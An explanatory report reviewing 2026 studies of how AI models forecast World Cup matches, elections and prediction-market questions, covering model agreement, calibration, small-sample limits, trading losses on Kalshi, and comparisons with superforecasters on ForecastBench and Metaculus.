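In *WC2026-Agents*, all four assistants picked the same result as most likely in 92% of matches. All six models in *WORLDCUP ARENA* agreed in 76%, perhaps partly because six models have more chances to differ than four. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, the correlation between two models' probabilities averaged 0.943.

The models learned from much the same writing about football, and it is often obvious which team is stronger. That seems to be enough to make their forecasts agree, even if they don't all read the same odds. Schröder and colleagues found that closed-book forecasts, made without any access to current odds, were about as similar to one another as open-book ones. Ding, Guo and Xu found that each assistant's win probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the market's, even though Gemini mentioned odds in only 12% of its forecasts.

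Combining forecasts this similar achieves little. Averaging the seven models in *LLM-SoccerArena* improved on the typical model by 0.005. A majority vote in *WORLDCUP ARENA* got 65.4% of results right, one match more than backing the favourite. Varghese and colleagues had one copy of their model criticise the forecasts from the news and statistics roles, and another copy combine them. In every match, at least two of the three likely scores in the combined forecast came from the original forecasts. The combined forecasts did no better than those from the news role alone.

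Agreement among models can also be mistaken for confirmation. Before the tournament, Schröder and colleagues asked seven models who would win each group, using four versions of the prompt. All 28 forecasts for Group K were for Portugal, but Colombia won it. All 13 systems in *WorldCupArena* predicted that Spain would beat Cape Verde by three or four goals, but the match ended 0–0. In WC2026-Agents, all four assistants were wrong about the same eight matches, and they had picked the favourite each time. One was Brazil's defeat by Norway, the match for which Coinbase had announced a false result.

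These misses may still have been reasonable forecasts. The market gave Spain an 89% chance of beating Cape Verde, and a favourite with those odds should fail to win about one match in nine. But a user who gets the same answer from three chatbots learns little more than from one, because when one is wrong, the others probably are too.

### Draws and the late rounds

The models in *WORLDCUP ARENA* each predicted between 8 and 14 draws, but 27 occurred. Much of this gap may come from the format, because each model had to name one result and a draw is rarely the most likely one. Wang, Bian and colleagues instead attribute the gap to excessive caution. If the home team had a 45% chance of winning, the away team 27%, and a draw 28% in each of 100 matches, about 28 would end in draws, but a forecaster who knew these exact probabilities would still name the home team every time.

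Probabilities are a fairer check. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, the models gave draws an average chance of 24.7%, and 27.9% of matches were level after 90 minutes. The interval around that gap easily includes zero. (A rate of 27.9% means 29 draws, so the two studies seem to have recorded a couple of results differently.)

Wang, Bian and colleagues also report that accuracy collapsed in the closest ties, late in the tournament, when the most information about the teams was available:

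| Round | Matches | Models' average | Backing the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group stage | 72 | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Round of 32 | 16 | 86.5% | 81.2% |
| Round of 16 | 8 | 52.1% | 75.0% |
| Quarter-finals | 4 | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Semi-finals | 2 | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Final and third-place match | 2 | 8.3% | 0.0% |

The striking figures in the last two rows each come from only two matches, and 8.3% means that one of 12 picks was right. Over all 32 knockout matches, the models picked correctly about 63% of the time, almost the same as in the group stage. The round of 32 was unusually easy to predict and the later rounds unusually hard, but with so few matches, that difference may be due to chance.

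Close matches are harder to forecast. In *WorldCupArena*, the systems picked the right result 55% of the time when the market gave no outcome more than a 50% chance, and 76% of the time when it gave one outcome at least a 65% chance. This comparison groups matches by their odds, so it does not depend on a handful of late games.

### Picking the whole tournament in advance

In *AI World Cup 2026* (Shianifar and Faiud, 2026), ten assistants each forecast the entire tournament once, before it began. Four picked Brazil as champion, three France, two Argentina and one Spain. GPT-5.5 Thinking, which picked Spain, finished first with 744 points.

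Points for the knockout bracket decided the ranking. Group-match points ranged only from 246 to 270, while knockout points ranged from 0 to 242, and total points correlated at 0.986 with knockout points. Perplexity Pro ranked first before knockout points were added but finished ninth because it got none.

Grok also got no knockout points, and bad football judgement cannot explain the two zeros. A bracket names 32 of the 48 teams for the first knockout round. Only 16 teams miss that round, so at least 16 of the 32 names must be right. Those are worth 32 points under the published rules. Grok had also picked France as champion, and France reached the semi-finals. Part of each bracket was most likely missing or unreadable. If so, the ranking partly measures whether an assistant returned a usable file.

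Picking the correct champion is weak evidence of a model's forecasting ability. Spain won, and three of the six models in *WORLDCUP ARENA* picked it, as did four of the 13 systems in *WorldCupArena* and five of the 28 forecasts in *LLM-SoccerArena*. The tournament has only one champion, so each study had only one outcome to test these picks against, however many models it included. A model could also reasonably have picked another team, since Opta's simulations still gave France a better chance than Spain with eight teams left.

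The models did better on broader questions. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, 91% of the group-winner picks were right, and the average forecast named 3.3 of the four semi-finalists. But several of those forecasts were inconsistent, because the 48 teams' chances of reaching the semi-finals did not add up to 400%, as they must when exactly four teams get there.

### Confidence and calibration

Shianifar and Faiud found no relationship between an assistant's average confidence and its accuracy in the group stage (the correlation was −0.06). This seems to conflict with the results of Schröder and colleagues, who sorted each model's forecasts by its stated confidence. The least confident group of forecasts had a Brier score of 0.620 and was right 50% of the time, compared with 0.423 and 73% for the most confident group.

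Shianifar and Faiud compared ten assistants with one another, and their accuracy barely differed. All ten got between 42 and 46 of the 72 group matches right, and a user could not have picked the best model by choosing the most confident one. Schröder and colleagues compared matches within each model, where confidence helped to tell that model's easier matches from its harder ones. Even then, the confidence figure was not a calibrated probability of being right.

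The probabilities for home wins, draws and away wins in *LLM-SoccerArena* were broadly calibrated, with wide intervals and no consistent bias. In WC2026-Agents, however, all four assistants and the market were underconfident, meaning that their top picks won more often than forecast. Favourites did unusually well at this tournament, so a developer who used these matches to push a system's forecasts away from 50% might make it overconfident at the next one.

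### What 104 matches can and cannot show

A model that picks the right result 64% of the time in the long run will usually get between 55% and 73% of 104 matches right. Nearly all the models in these studies fall within that range.

Comparing two models on the same matches removes some of the noise, because the same upsets affect both. But when the models mostly agree, few matches distinguish them. Suppose two models pick differently in eight matches and exactly one of them is right each time. If the models were equally good, a split of 6–2 or wider would still happen 29% of the time. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, none of the 21 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant. In *WORLDCUP ARENA*, Claude finished first, but when the researchers resampled the 104 matches 10,000 times, it came first in only 54% of the samples. Adding up the points in five ways produced three different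 winners.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's rank varied widely between tests. It had the best Brier score of seven models in *LLM-SoccerArena*, the worst of four in WC2026-Agents, and the fewest match points of six in *WORLDCUP ARENA*. Chance could explain this, as could differences in the prompts, search tools and scoring rules. Either way, a user could not have relied on any one of these rankings to choose a model.

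Pitcan's results show roughly how many matches are needed to tell two forecasters apart. The market beat the statistical model of Serie A by 0.0067 on the ranked probability score, which is related to the Brier score but treats a draw as lying between the two wins. Over 2,660 matches, the interval for this difference was 0.0046 to 0.0088, so the market was clearly better. Over 104 matches, the interval would be about five times as wide, from roughly −0.004 to 0.017, so the same difference would not show that the market was better.

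Although the sample is small, the interval for the difference between Gemini and the closing odds is narrow enough to make a large advantage on either side unlikely, at least for this tournament. The benefit of offering search is also distinguishable from noise, because Schröder and colleagues averaged it over seven models and two prompts. It is the only controlled difference in these studies with much evidence behind it, and even so, the lower end of its interval is close to zero.

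The studies do not independently confirm one another. Several found that models roughly matched the betting market, but they tested many of the same models on the same matches. Favourites also did well in the tournament, which inflated the scores of every forecaster that followed them. With more upsets, all the models could have scored worse at once.

Schröder and colleagues planned to extend their test to the Spanish, English and German leagues from August 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December. Together these leagues play 1,066 matches a season, a much larger sample that would make the intervals about a third as wide. However, if the prompts still name both teams, even a full season will not show how a model forecasts when it has to work out the current state of the competition for itself.

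## What happens with elections and prediction markets

In the World Cup tests, the prompt named the two teams, but a question such as "Will Democrats win the Senate?" includes no candidates, polls or vote count. Many such questions do have a market price, which combines much of that information in a single number.

### How trades become a probability

On the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, a "yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens and a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't, so a pair is always worth $1. If one person will pay 60 cents for "yes" and another will pay 40 cents for "no", their money covers the payout and the trade can go ahead. The price of "yes" implies that the event has about a 60% chance of happening.

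Suppose a new poll convinces a trader that the chance is 70%. Each "yes" contract bought at 60 cents would earn 10 cents on average, so the trader has a reason to keep buying until the price nears 70 cents. Anyone who thinks the price is too high has a reason to sell. The price therefore reflects the polls, news and forecasts that traders know about, weighted by how much money they will bet. A forecaster who wants to beat it must know something the traders have missed or judge the same information better.

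A single upset can't show that a prediction market's price was wrong, because even a heavy favorite sometimes loses. In August 2026, Kalshi gave a candidate named Hong a 95% chance of winning a Wisconsin election, and Hong lost. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, replied to critics that 95% still left the underdog a one-in-20 chance (Fortune, 2026).

Good election forecasts can match or beat prediction market prices. Before the US midterms on 3 November 2026, Polymarket gave Democrats a 94.5% chance of winning the House and a 76% chance of winning the Senate, and Kalshi's prices were almost the same. Democrats won both. Silver Bulletin (96% and 82%) and FiftyPlusOne (98% and 79%), two forecasts based largely on polls, had given them higher chances in both chambers, while The Economist had rated the Senate a toss-up. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*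 (Morris, 2026) reports these figures, and Morris is evaluating his own model.

Morris also reports that FiftyPlusOne's forecast for each chamber beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from 1 August. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because every day's forecast concerned the same two outcomes, and a forecaster who always gives the eventual winner a higher probability will win every day. A New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) found that markets did no better than election forecasts for most of the race, but did better near Election Day as the polls became stale.

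### Measuring an edge over the price

Foresight Arena, the benchmark by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, measures a forecaster's edge as the price's Brier score minus the forecaster's. If the price implies a probability b, the forecaster says p, and y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the edge on one question is

(b − y)² − (p − y)²

Suppose the price implies 60% and the forecaster says 80%. If the event happens, the edge is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. If it doesn't, the edge is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. When the true chance is q, the average edge is

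(b − q)² − (p − q)²

so the forecaster comes out ahead only by being closer to the truth than the price is. If the true chance is 70%, both are 10 points off and the average edge is zero. If it is 80%, the forecaster is exactly right and gains 0.04 on average, but still loses 0.28 on one question in five. That is why it takes hundreds of questions to detect a small edge. Someone who copies the price has an edge of exactly zero every time.

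In Foresight Arena, AI agents submit their forecasts in scrambled form before a deadline and reveal them afterwards, so they can't copy one another or change their answers. The system records the midpoint between Polymarket's buying and selling prices at the deadline.

The published leaderboard is simulated. Its model names, such as "claude-opus-4-5" with an edge of 0.005 and "glm-4-7" with −0.008, are placeholders for simulated forecasters, so the numbers don't measure the real models' performance. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov plan to publish live results later.

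### Forecasting 3,000 markets from memory

Li and colleagues tested models on 3,000 Polymarket questions drawn from more than 600,000 resolved markets, showing them only the question. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onward, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for the base rate. The newer Claude models were no better than the older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

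Scores differed more between subjects than between the Claude models:

| Category | Questions | Four Claude models | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 64 | 0.165–0.219 | 0.205 | 0.220 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102–0.229 | 0.143 | 0.149 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.195–0.208 | 0.216 | 0.229 |
| Cryptocurrency | 178 | 0.164–0.176 | 0.192 | 0.203 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.159–0.190 | 0.179 | 0.274 |
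| Weather | 115 | 0.123–0.166 | 0.171 | 0.210 |
| Other | 745 | 0.198–0.202 | 0.225 | 0.248 |

The politics scores are hard to interpret. For the full set, the 95% interval around Opus 4.1's score extends 0.010 in each direction. For the 64 politics questions alone, it would be about five times as wide, so a score of 0.179 is compatible with a range of about 0.13 to 0.23. Li and colleagues also don't report base-rate scores by category, so a low score on weather may only mean that most of the weather questions had the same answer.

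Some of the outcomes could have been in the training data. Li and colleagues label questions from 30 June 2025 onward "post-cutoff" for every model, but they list Claude Sonnet 4.6's cutoff as January 2026. More than 480 of its 1,152 "post-cutoff" questions had resolved by then. The number is about 50 for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.1.

This leakage doesn't seem to have helped Sonnet 4.6 much, since it did no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the same questions. The Claude models also scored worse on questions that resolved before 2025, whose outcomes they could all have learned. But they may have remembered some outcomes from the most heavily traded markets. All four Claude models did better on the most-traded third than on the least-traded third among the older questions, but worse among the newer ones. A model is most likely to remember famous events, such as national elections.

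The study has no market prices to compare with, so it can't show how far the models were from the traders.

### What a frozen archive adds

In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) tested what retrieved evidence adds to a model's memory. Nine small and mid-sized open-weight models forecast 216 resolved Polymarket questions twice, once from memory and once after searching a fixed archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. The searches returned only text written before the forecast date, which was the day before the market closed or 31 January 2026, whichever came first. All nine models predate the test period.

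| Model | Memory only | With archive | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.234 | 0.179 | 0.055 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.214 | 0.184 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.261 | 0.213 | 0.048 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.218 | 0.027 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.250 | 0.230 | 0.020 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.281 | 0.242 | 0.039 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.297 | 0.262 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.375 | 0.292 | 0.083 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.318 | −0.062 |

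From memory, only three of the nine models beat the score of 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. With the archive, six did. The exception, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes long chains of reasoning, which Ye and colleagues suspect left too little room for the evidence.

The test probably overstates the benefit of search, because Ye and colleagues chose the questions in a way that a real forecaster can't. They used Qwen3-32B, one of the nine models tested, to look for Reddit posts that supported the eventual outcome, and kept only markets with strong evidence.

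Even so, retrieval didn't help with every subject. Ye and colleagues counted how many wrong answers it corrected and how many right answers it made wrong, across eight of the models. Sports had a net gain of 16 correct answers and awards a net gain of 12, while elections and politics had a net loss of 7 and entertainment a net loss of 31. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a given song would top the Billboard chart. The correct answer was nearly always "no", and models working from memory usually gave it. With the archive, they found fans' excitement about the song and treated it as evidence for "yes". Political forums contain plenty of enthusiasm too, but a net loss of 7 is too small to show that it misled the models in the same way.

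For two models, Ye and colleagues also varied the forecast date. Qwen3-8B scored 0.216 when it forecast a quarter of the way through a market's duration and 0.215 when it forecast at the end. One would expect later news to help more. The difference may be small partly because the archive ended weeks before many of the markets closed.

*HINDCAST* records the market price at the forecast date, but its results tables give no Brier score for that price. The tables therefore show how much the archive helped these models, but not whether the models could have beaten the market.

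### Trading with real money

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the current prices and a summary of its own bets. It could then search the web, take notes and trade, with at most 15% of its account in any one market. All six lost money:

| Model | Return over 57 days | Trades | Profitable share of bets held until the result |
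|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% |

The largest cause was bad weather forecasts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues chose the available markets, and between 71% and 97% of each model's settled bets were on questions like the day's high temperature in New York. The results are therefore very weak evidence of how well the models forecast elections. Only Claude had a meaningful number of settled political bets, and it made money on eight of 15.

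The models also managed their bets badly. They tended to sell winning bets early and hold losing ones to the end, and some put large sums into subjects where they had little success. On 6 February, Grok 4.20 was up 15.5%. Five days later it lost 9% of its account in one session, when several related bets failed together. Models that did more research did not earn more.

Trading itself costs money because the buying price is often 2 to 5 cents above the selling price. Someone who buys at 50 cents and immediately sells at 48 loses 4%. The models closed more than half of their positions early, so they paid this cost often. A model whose probabilities exactly matched the market's would still have lost money.

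The share of profitable bets doesn't measure forecasting skill either, because it ignores the price paid. A trader who buys contracts at 20 cents breaks even by winning one time in five, but at 80 cents has to win four times in five. GLM-4.7 lost the least money despite a success rate of only 31%.

From 9 February, the same models also traded on Polymarket, where they could pick any market. Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades, and the other five lost between 0.1% and 2.7%. They may have chosen better markets or risked less. Grok 4.20 made only 18 trades.

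*Prediction Arena* also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6%, but this came from three days of trading with simulated money, where every order goes through even if no real trader would take the other side. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10% over the same three days.

The evidence for much better results is anecdotal. Alexander met one founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another whose company said it was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but both founders sell forecasting systems, and he cites no audited trading records. Such stories are also subject to selection bias, since people whose bots lost money are less likely to talk about it.

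The stories could be true without contradicting *Prediction Arena*, which tested general models with simple tools rather than systems built for forecasting. The first founder told Alexander that he could not do it again, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. A mispriced market with few traders may be worth a few thousand dollars to whoever finds it first, and their buying corrects the price.

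### What goes out of date during a campaign

The facts behind an election forecast go out of date at different speeds. The list of candidates changes for months as people enter, withdraw or lose primaries. Polls lose value over weeks. On election night, the vote count can change every few minutes.

An old poll can mislead even when a model quotes it correctly. Suppose a candidate leads by 4 points, and polls typically miss the final margin by 4 points in the last week of a campaign but by 8 points three months earlier. The lead then implies about an 84% chance of winning if the poll is from the last week, but only about 69% if it is from three months earlier. A model that mistakes an August poll for one from late October will be too confident that the leader will win.

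Chatbots made many factual errors during the midterm campaign. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six chatbots wrote more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a US Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. In 48% of cases, the chatbots did not give the congressional district for the address. They often got false information from websites that appeared to be partly AI-generated, so web searches sometimes caused the errors.

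If a user then asked who would win the Missouri race, a chatbot could give a plausible probability for an election that did not exist, and there would never be a result to check it against.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a larger study, which had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI services by late October. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports errors about both voting rules and candidates. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises NPR's coverage of the study from the day before the election. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in three voting questions,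 Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

A wrong registration deadline rarely affects a forecast of who will win, but naming the wrong candidate can make it worthless. So the 13.9% figure is not an estimate of how often election forecasts start from a false premise.

### Models and the 2026 midterms

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of models' probabilities for the midterms by early December. There are several informal ones.

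The most useful test is in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026), published two weeks before the vote. Wheeler told ten chatbots to read the polls, the betting markets and his own election model, then name the winner of each chamber. All ten correctly picked Democrats for both. When he took those sources away, six of the ten picked Republicans to keep the Senate.

Current information clearly changed the answers, but this was a single election, and the ten chatbots read much the same pages. The six wrong answers did not necessarily reflect poor judgement. According to Morris, Polymarket's price for a Democratic Senate averaged only 52% from late May to Election Day. A model whose knowledge ended in the spring would have had good reason to call the Senate close. Wheeler also asked only for a winner, so the answers don't show how confident the models were.

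The AI company Opper runs a website where models vote on questions. In its poll *2026 midterm results*, recorded before the election, three of 23 models picked Democrats to win both chambers, eleven picked them to win only the House, and nine picked them to win only the Senate. Markets and forecasters thought Democrats were much more likely to win the House than the Senate. At least one of the nine, Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, misunderstood the question and reasoned that parties usually field candidates in both chambers.

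In Opper's *What is the most likely outcome of the 2026 U.S. midterm elections?*, six models debated and all wrongly predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate. Gemini 3.5 Flash reported making its prediction more precise because of the others' arguments, especially Claude Fable 5's.

Two other debates on Opper show how a forecast can go wrong before the model assesses the race. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote that Republicans held narrow majorities "if they win in 2024", as if that election had not yet happened. It still gave Democrats more than a 60% chance of taking at least one chamber, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. In the other debate, a Perplexity model received irrelevant search results in Korean. It interpreted its instructions as requiring it to rely on those results, did not use information about US elections from its training, and predicted that Democrats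 would win neither chamber.

Election night in the Texas primaries of March 2026 was another live test. Kalshi gave Ken Paxton an 82% chance of winning the Republican Senate nomination, while a polling average had him only 2.3 points ahead of John Cornyn. The 82% was a price for the nomination, which the first round did not settle. On the morning of the primary, Polymarket posted that Paxton was "projected to win" it, but he came second. The post presented a probability as if it were news, and a model that found it in a search could easily have mistaken it for a result.

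Free Systems' *An agentic experiment in Texas* describes how two political scientists traded that night. Their statistical model estimated the vote in the rest of the state from the counties that had reported, and they used Claude Code to build a live display around it in an hour or two. Cornyn led by 8.6 points in early results, but their model projected a narrow win. They bought contracts on a margin of 0 to 3 points at 20 cents each. Cornyn finished about 1.2 points ahead, and their bets gained 24% overall.

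They also ran a team of AI agents modelled on the AIA Forecaster, with no human expert involved. The agents were still researching when prices moved, and some of their reasoning made little sense. One cited the Democratic Senate nomination in Texas as a reason to buy contracts on Trump's impeachment. The test covered only one night of trading, no score was published for the agents, and the author advises an investor in Kalshi. Slowness is still a plausible weakness, because an agent that takes ten minutes to research a county's results may base its forecast on a count that has already changed.

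## How AI forecasters compare with the best humans

A market price combines the views of good and bad forecasters, so a model can match it without matching the best people. In 2023, Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4 in a Metaculus tournament, where it did significantly worse than the human crowd and no better than answering 50% every time. In 2024, a team that included both of them reported that the combined forecasts of 12 models were about as accurate as a human crowd's, though on only 31 questions. Halawi and colleagues built a system the same year that came close to the crowd's accuracy but did not match it. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 trailed superforecasters, people with a long record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, on ForecastBench. Its difficulty-adjusted Brier score was 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. The general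 public had dropped to 22nd on the benchmark, from second a year earlier. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and expected models to catch up with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, publishes 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Software generates half of them from public data series. One was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. The other half come from four prediction platforms, and one of those was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

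On the main leaderboard, developers may use any method, including search and several models at once. The questions also describe much of the current situation. Dataset questions give the current record holder or the latest value of the series, and market questions give the market price, though this information is usually about ten days old. A new entry joins this leaderboard only after 50 days, because rankings based on fewer results are unreliable. A preliminary leaderboard covers only dataset questions and typically shows a new entry after about ten days.

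The human forecasts all date from 21 July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. The leaderboard uses their median forecast. According to Dominus, 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved by August 2026, so half of their overall score depends on those 57 outcomes.

### Level with superforecasters in July 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The superforecasters still ranked first overall, but their lead over several AI systems was not statistically significant. If Cassi AI's system, the closest, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. These results are compatible with parity, but also with the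 superforecasters being slightly better.

On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters, but its lead is small. In August, Dominus calculated that the system had beaten the market's Brier score by 0.022, compared with 0.017 for the superforecasters. Each figure has a 95% interval of about ±0.017. With hundreds of entries on the leaderboard, the top one has probably also had some luck.

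AI's lead looks firmer on dataset questions, where 17 entries outranked the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. The Institute thinks these questions suit language models because answering them involves looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. It is unlikely that all 17 entries ranked higher through independent luck. However, they are all compared with the same human score, so if the difficulty adjustment is unfair to the superforecasters, all 17 benefit.

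The Institute warns that the comparison gets less reliable as the human forecasts age. The superforecasters and current systems have no questions in common, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. For market questions, that adjustment assumes that prices were as easy to beat in 2024 as in 2026. Real-money markets have grown enormously since 2024. If that growth has made their prices more accurate, the comparison understates how well the AI systems do against the humans.

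Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, argues in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human score is too low for other reasons. It notes that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Its own forecasters discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and it cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals. Superforecasters in 2026 can also use AI for research, which would have helped much less in 2024.

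Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions are as different from the dataset questions as the Institute suggests. Two of the market questions were whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system that can look up the goals scored so far, or the temperatures for the first half of the month, has much of the answer. Looking up such data is a useful skill for forecasting ongoing events, but market questions are supposed to test judgement about unusual events.

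New human forecasts would answer the objection about age, but they could answer the one about teamwork only if the format also changed. The Institute planned a new round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results from it by early December.

### How much comes from the market price

The most serious criticism of the parity claim is that a system can do well on market questions by copying the price in its prompt. GPT-4.5 mostly did this. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices it received on 122 market questions, and 26 forecasts matched the price exactly. GPT-4.5 led all other models on these questions, including several newer ones.

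Paleka and colleagues argue that a system that can find human forecasts of a question can reach human accuracy by relying on them, so its score is weak evidence of how it would do on a question that nobody has forecast. A user's question about a local election or an amateur tournament is often of this kind, because there is no prediction market to copy.

Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts from ForecastBench against the market to find out how much forecasters add beyond the market price. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, a few of the 527 would appear to beat the market by luck.

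Without the correction, two did beat it: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two should be treated separately because others had singled them out before the analysis. That holds for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's standard of comparison from the start, but it is less convincing for Cassi's system. The Institute singled that system out because it had scored so well on market questions, so luck could have influenced the choice.

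Dominus compared the forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was harder to beat than the older price given in the prompt. The newer price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so an entrant that copied the older price would have done worse than the market. The newer price is still a fair standard for most of the leading entrants, because a system with search could have looked it up. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard in August did no better than they would have by submitting the older price unchanged.

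It is hard to tell from the forecasts alone which systems copy market prices. One anonymous entry near the top was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. But half of all market questions had a price below 5% or above 95%, and on those, two independent forecasters would often give nearly the same number.

The superforecasters also received the market prices, and some used them. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Since both the AI systems and the superforecasters could copy the prices, copying is a poor explanation for why the systems matched these forecasters. But it does weaken any claim that the systems can forecast equally well without a market.

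When Dominus asked about the scoring, the Institute replied that entrants on the main leaderboard have tools, so the price on the due date is the right standard for them. Under its scoring rule, a forecaster can rank above the market only by beating that price. A system therefore can't rank above the market by copying the price, but the rule doesn't measure how much of a system's score comes from it.

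The Financial Times tested AI on US interest-rate decisions, for which there are very good market prices. According to Good Judgment, the AI system matched the market in a backtest starting in November 2024. The system's explanation for one meeting cited heavy reliance on market trackers. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters did better than both in September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. If the market was at 92%, its Brier score for that meeting was 0.0064, so the superforecasters' advantage over it was very small. The Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the backtest covers few outcomes.

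Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) makes a broader comparison between humans and a market, but includes no AI. On the day before the midterms, superforecasters scored 0.086 across 16 races and Polymarket's prices scored 0.101 (lower is better). These figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished, but the superforecasters were ahead either way. About three quarters of their lead came from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where they had given the winning Democrats a better chance than the market did. Anyone who leaned slightly more towards the Democrats everywhere would have gained in all three states, so the result is closer to one good judgement than to three separate ones.

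### Professionals against bots on the same questions

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, people and bots forecast the same questions at about the same time, so their scores can be compared without adjusting for difficulty or relying on old human scores. In spring 2026, 173 bots took part. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their record on its site, answered 99 of the 297 scored questions, including one on how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

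The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of those three days. They could not see the professionals' forecasts, though a bot with search might find a market price for the same event. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so no bot could make the team through luck on the shared questions. It then combined each team's forecasts and compared the two results using the head-to-head score, in which a negative number means the professionals did better.

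| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6 (estimated from the p-value) |

The bots made no clear progress in the first four tournaments, then closed nearly all of the gap in under a year. The intervals for April–June 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart, so the change is very unlikely to be due to chance. A score of −1.25 means that when the professionals gave the eventual outcome a probability of 70%, the bots typically gave it about 69%.

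*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93.5% of the time. Judging by the p-value, the test was imprecise enough that either team could really be about six points better, and chance could easily have produced the further narrowing since spring.

The professionals look stronger as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten scored higher than every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than the professionals. In spring, the best bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while the team of ten bots scored −1.25. The professionals could already learn from one another before submitting, so their individual scores partly reflect the group's work.

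Only the best bots match the professionals. When Wilson combined all 274 bots from the summer tournament, they scored −12.08, about as far behind the professionals as the top ten had been in 2024. A bot chosen without checking its record probably won't match a professional.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament of about 50 questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal, and both people and bots can enter. Humans came first and second in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third, as Alexander reported in July. Metaculus forecasters then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup.

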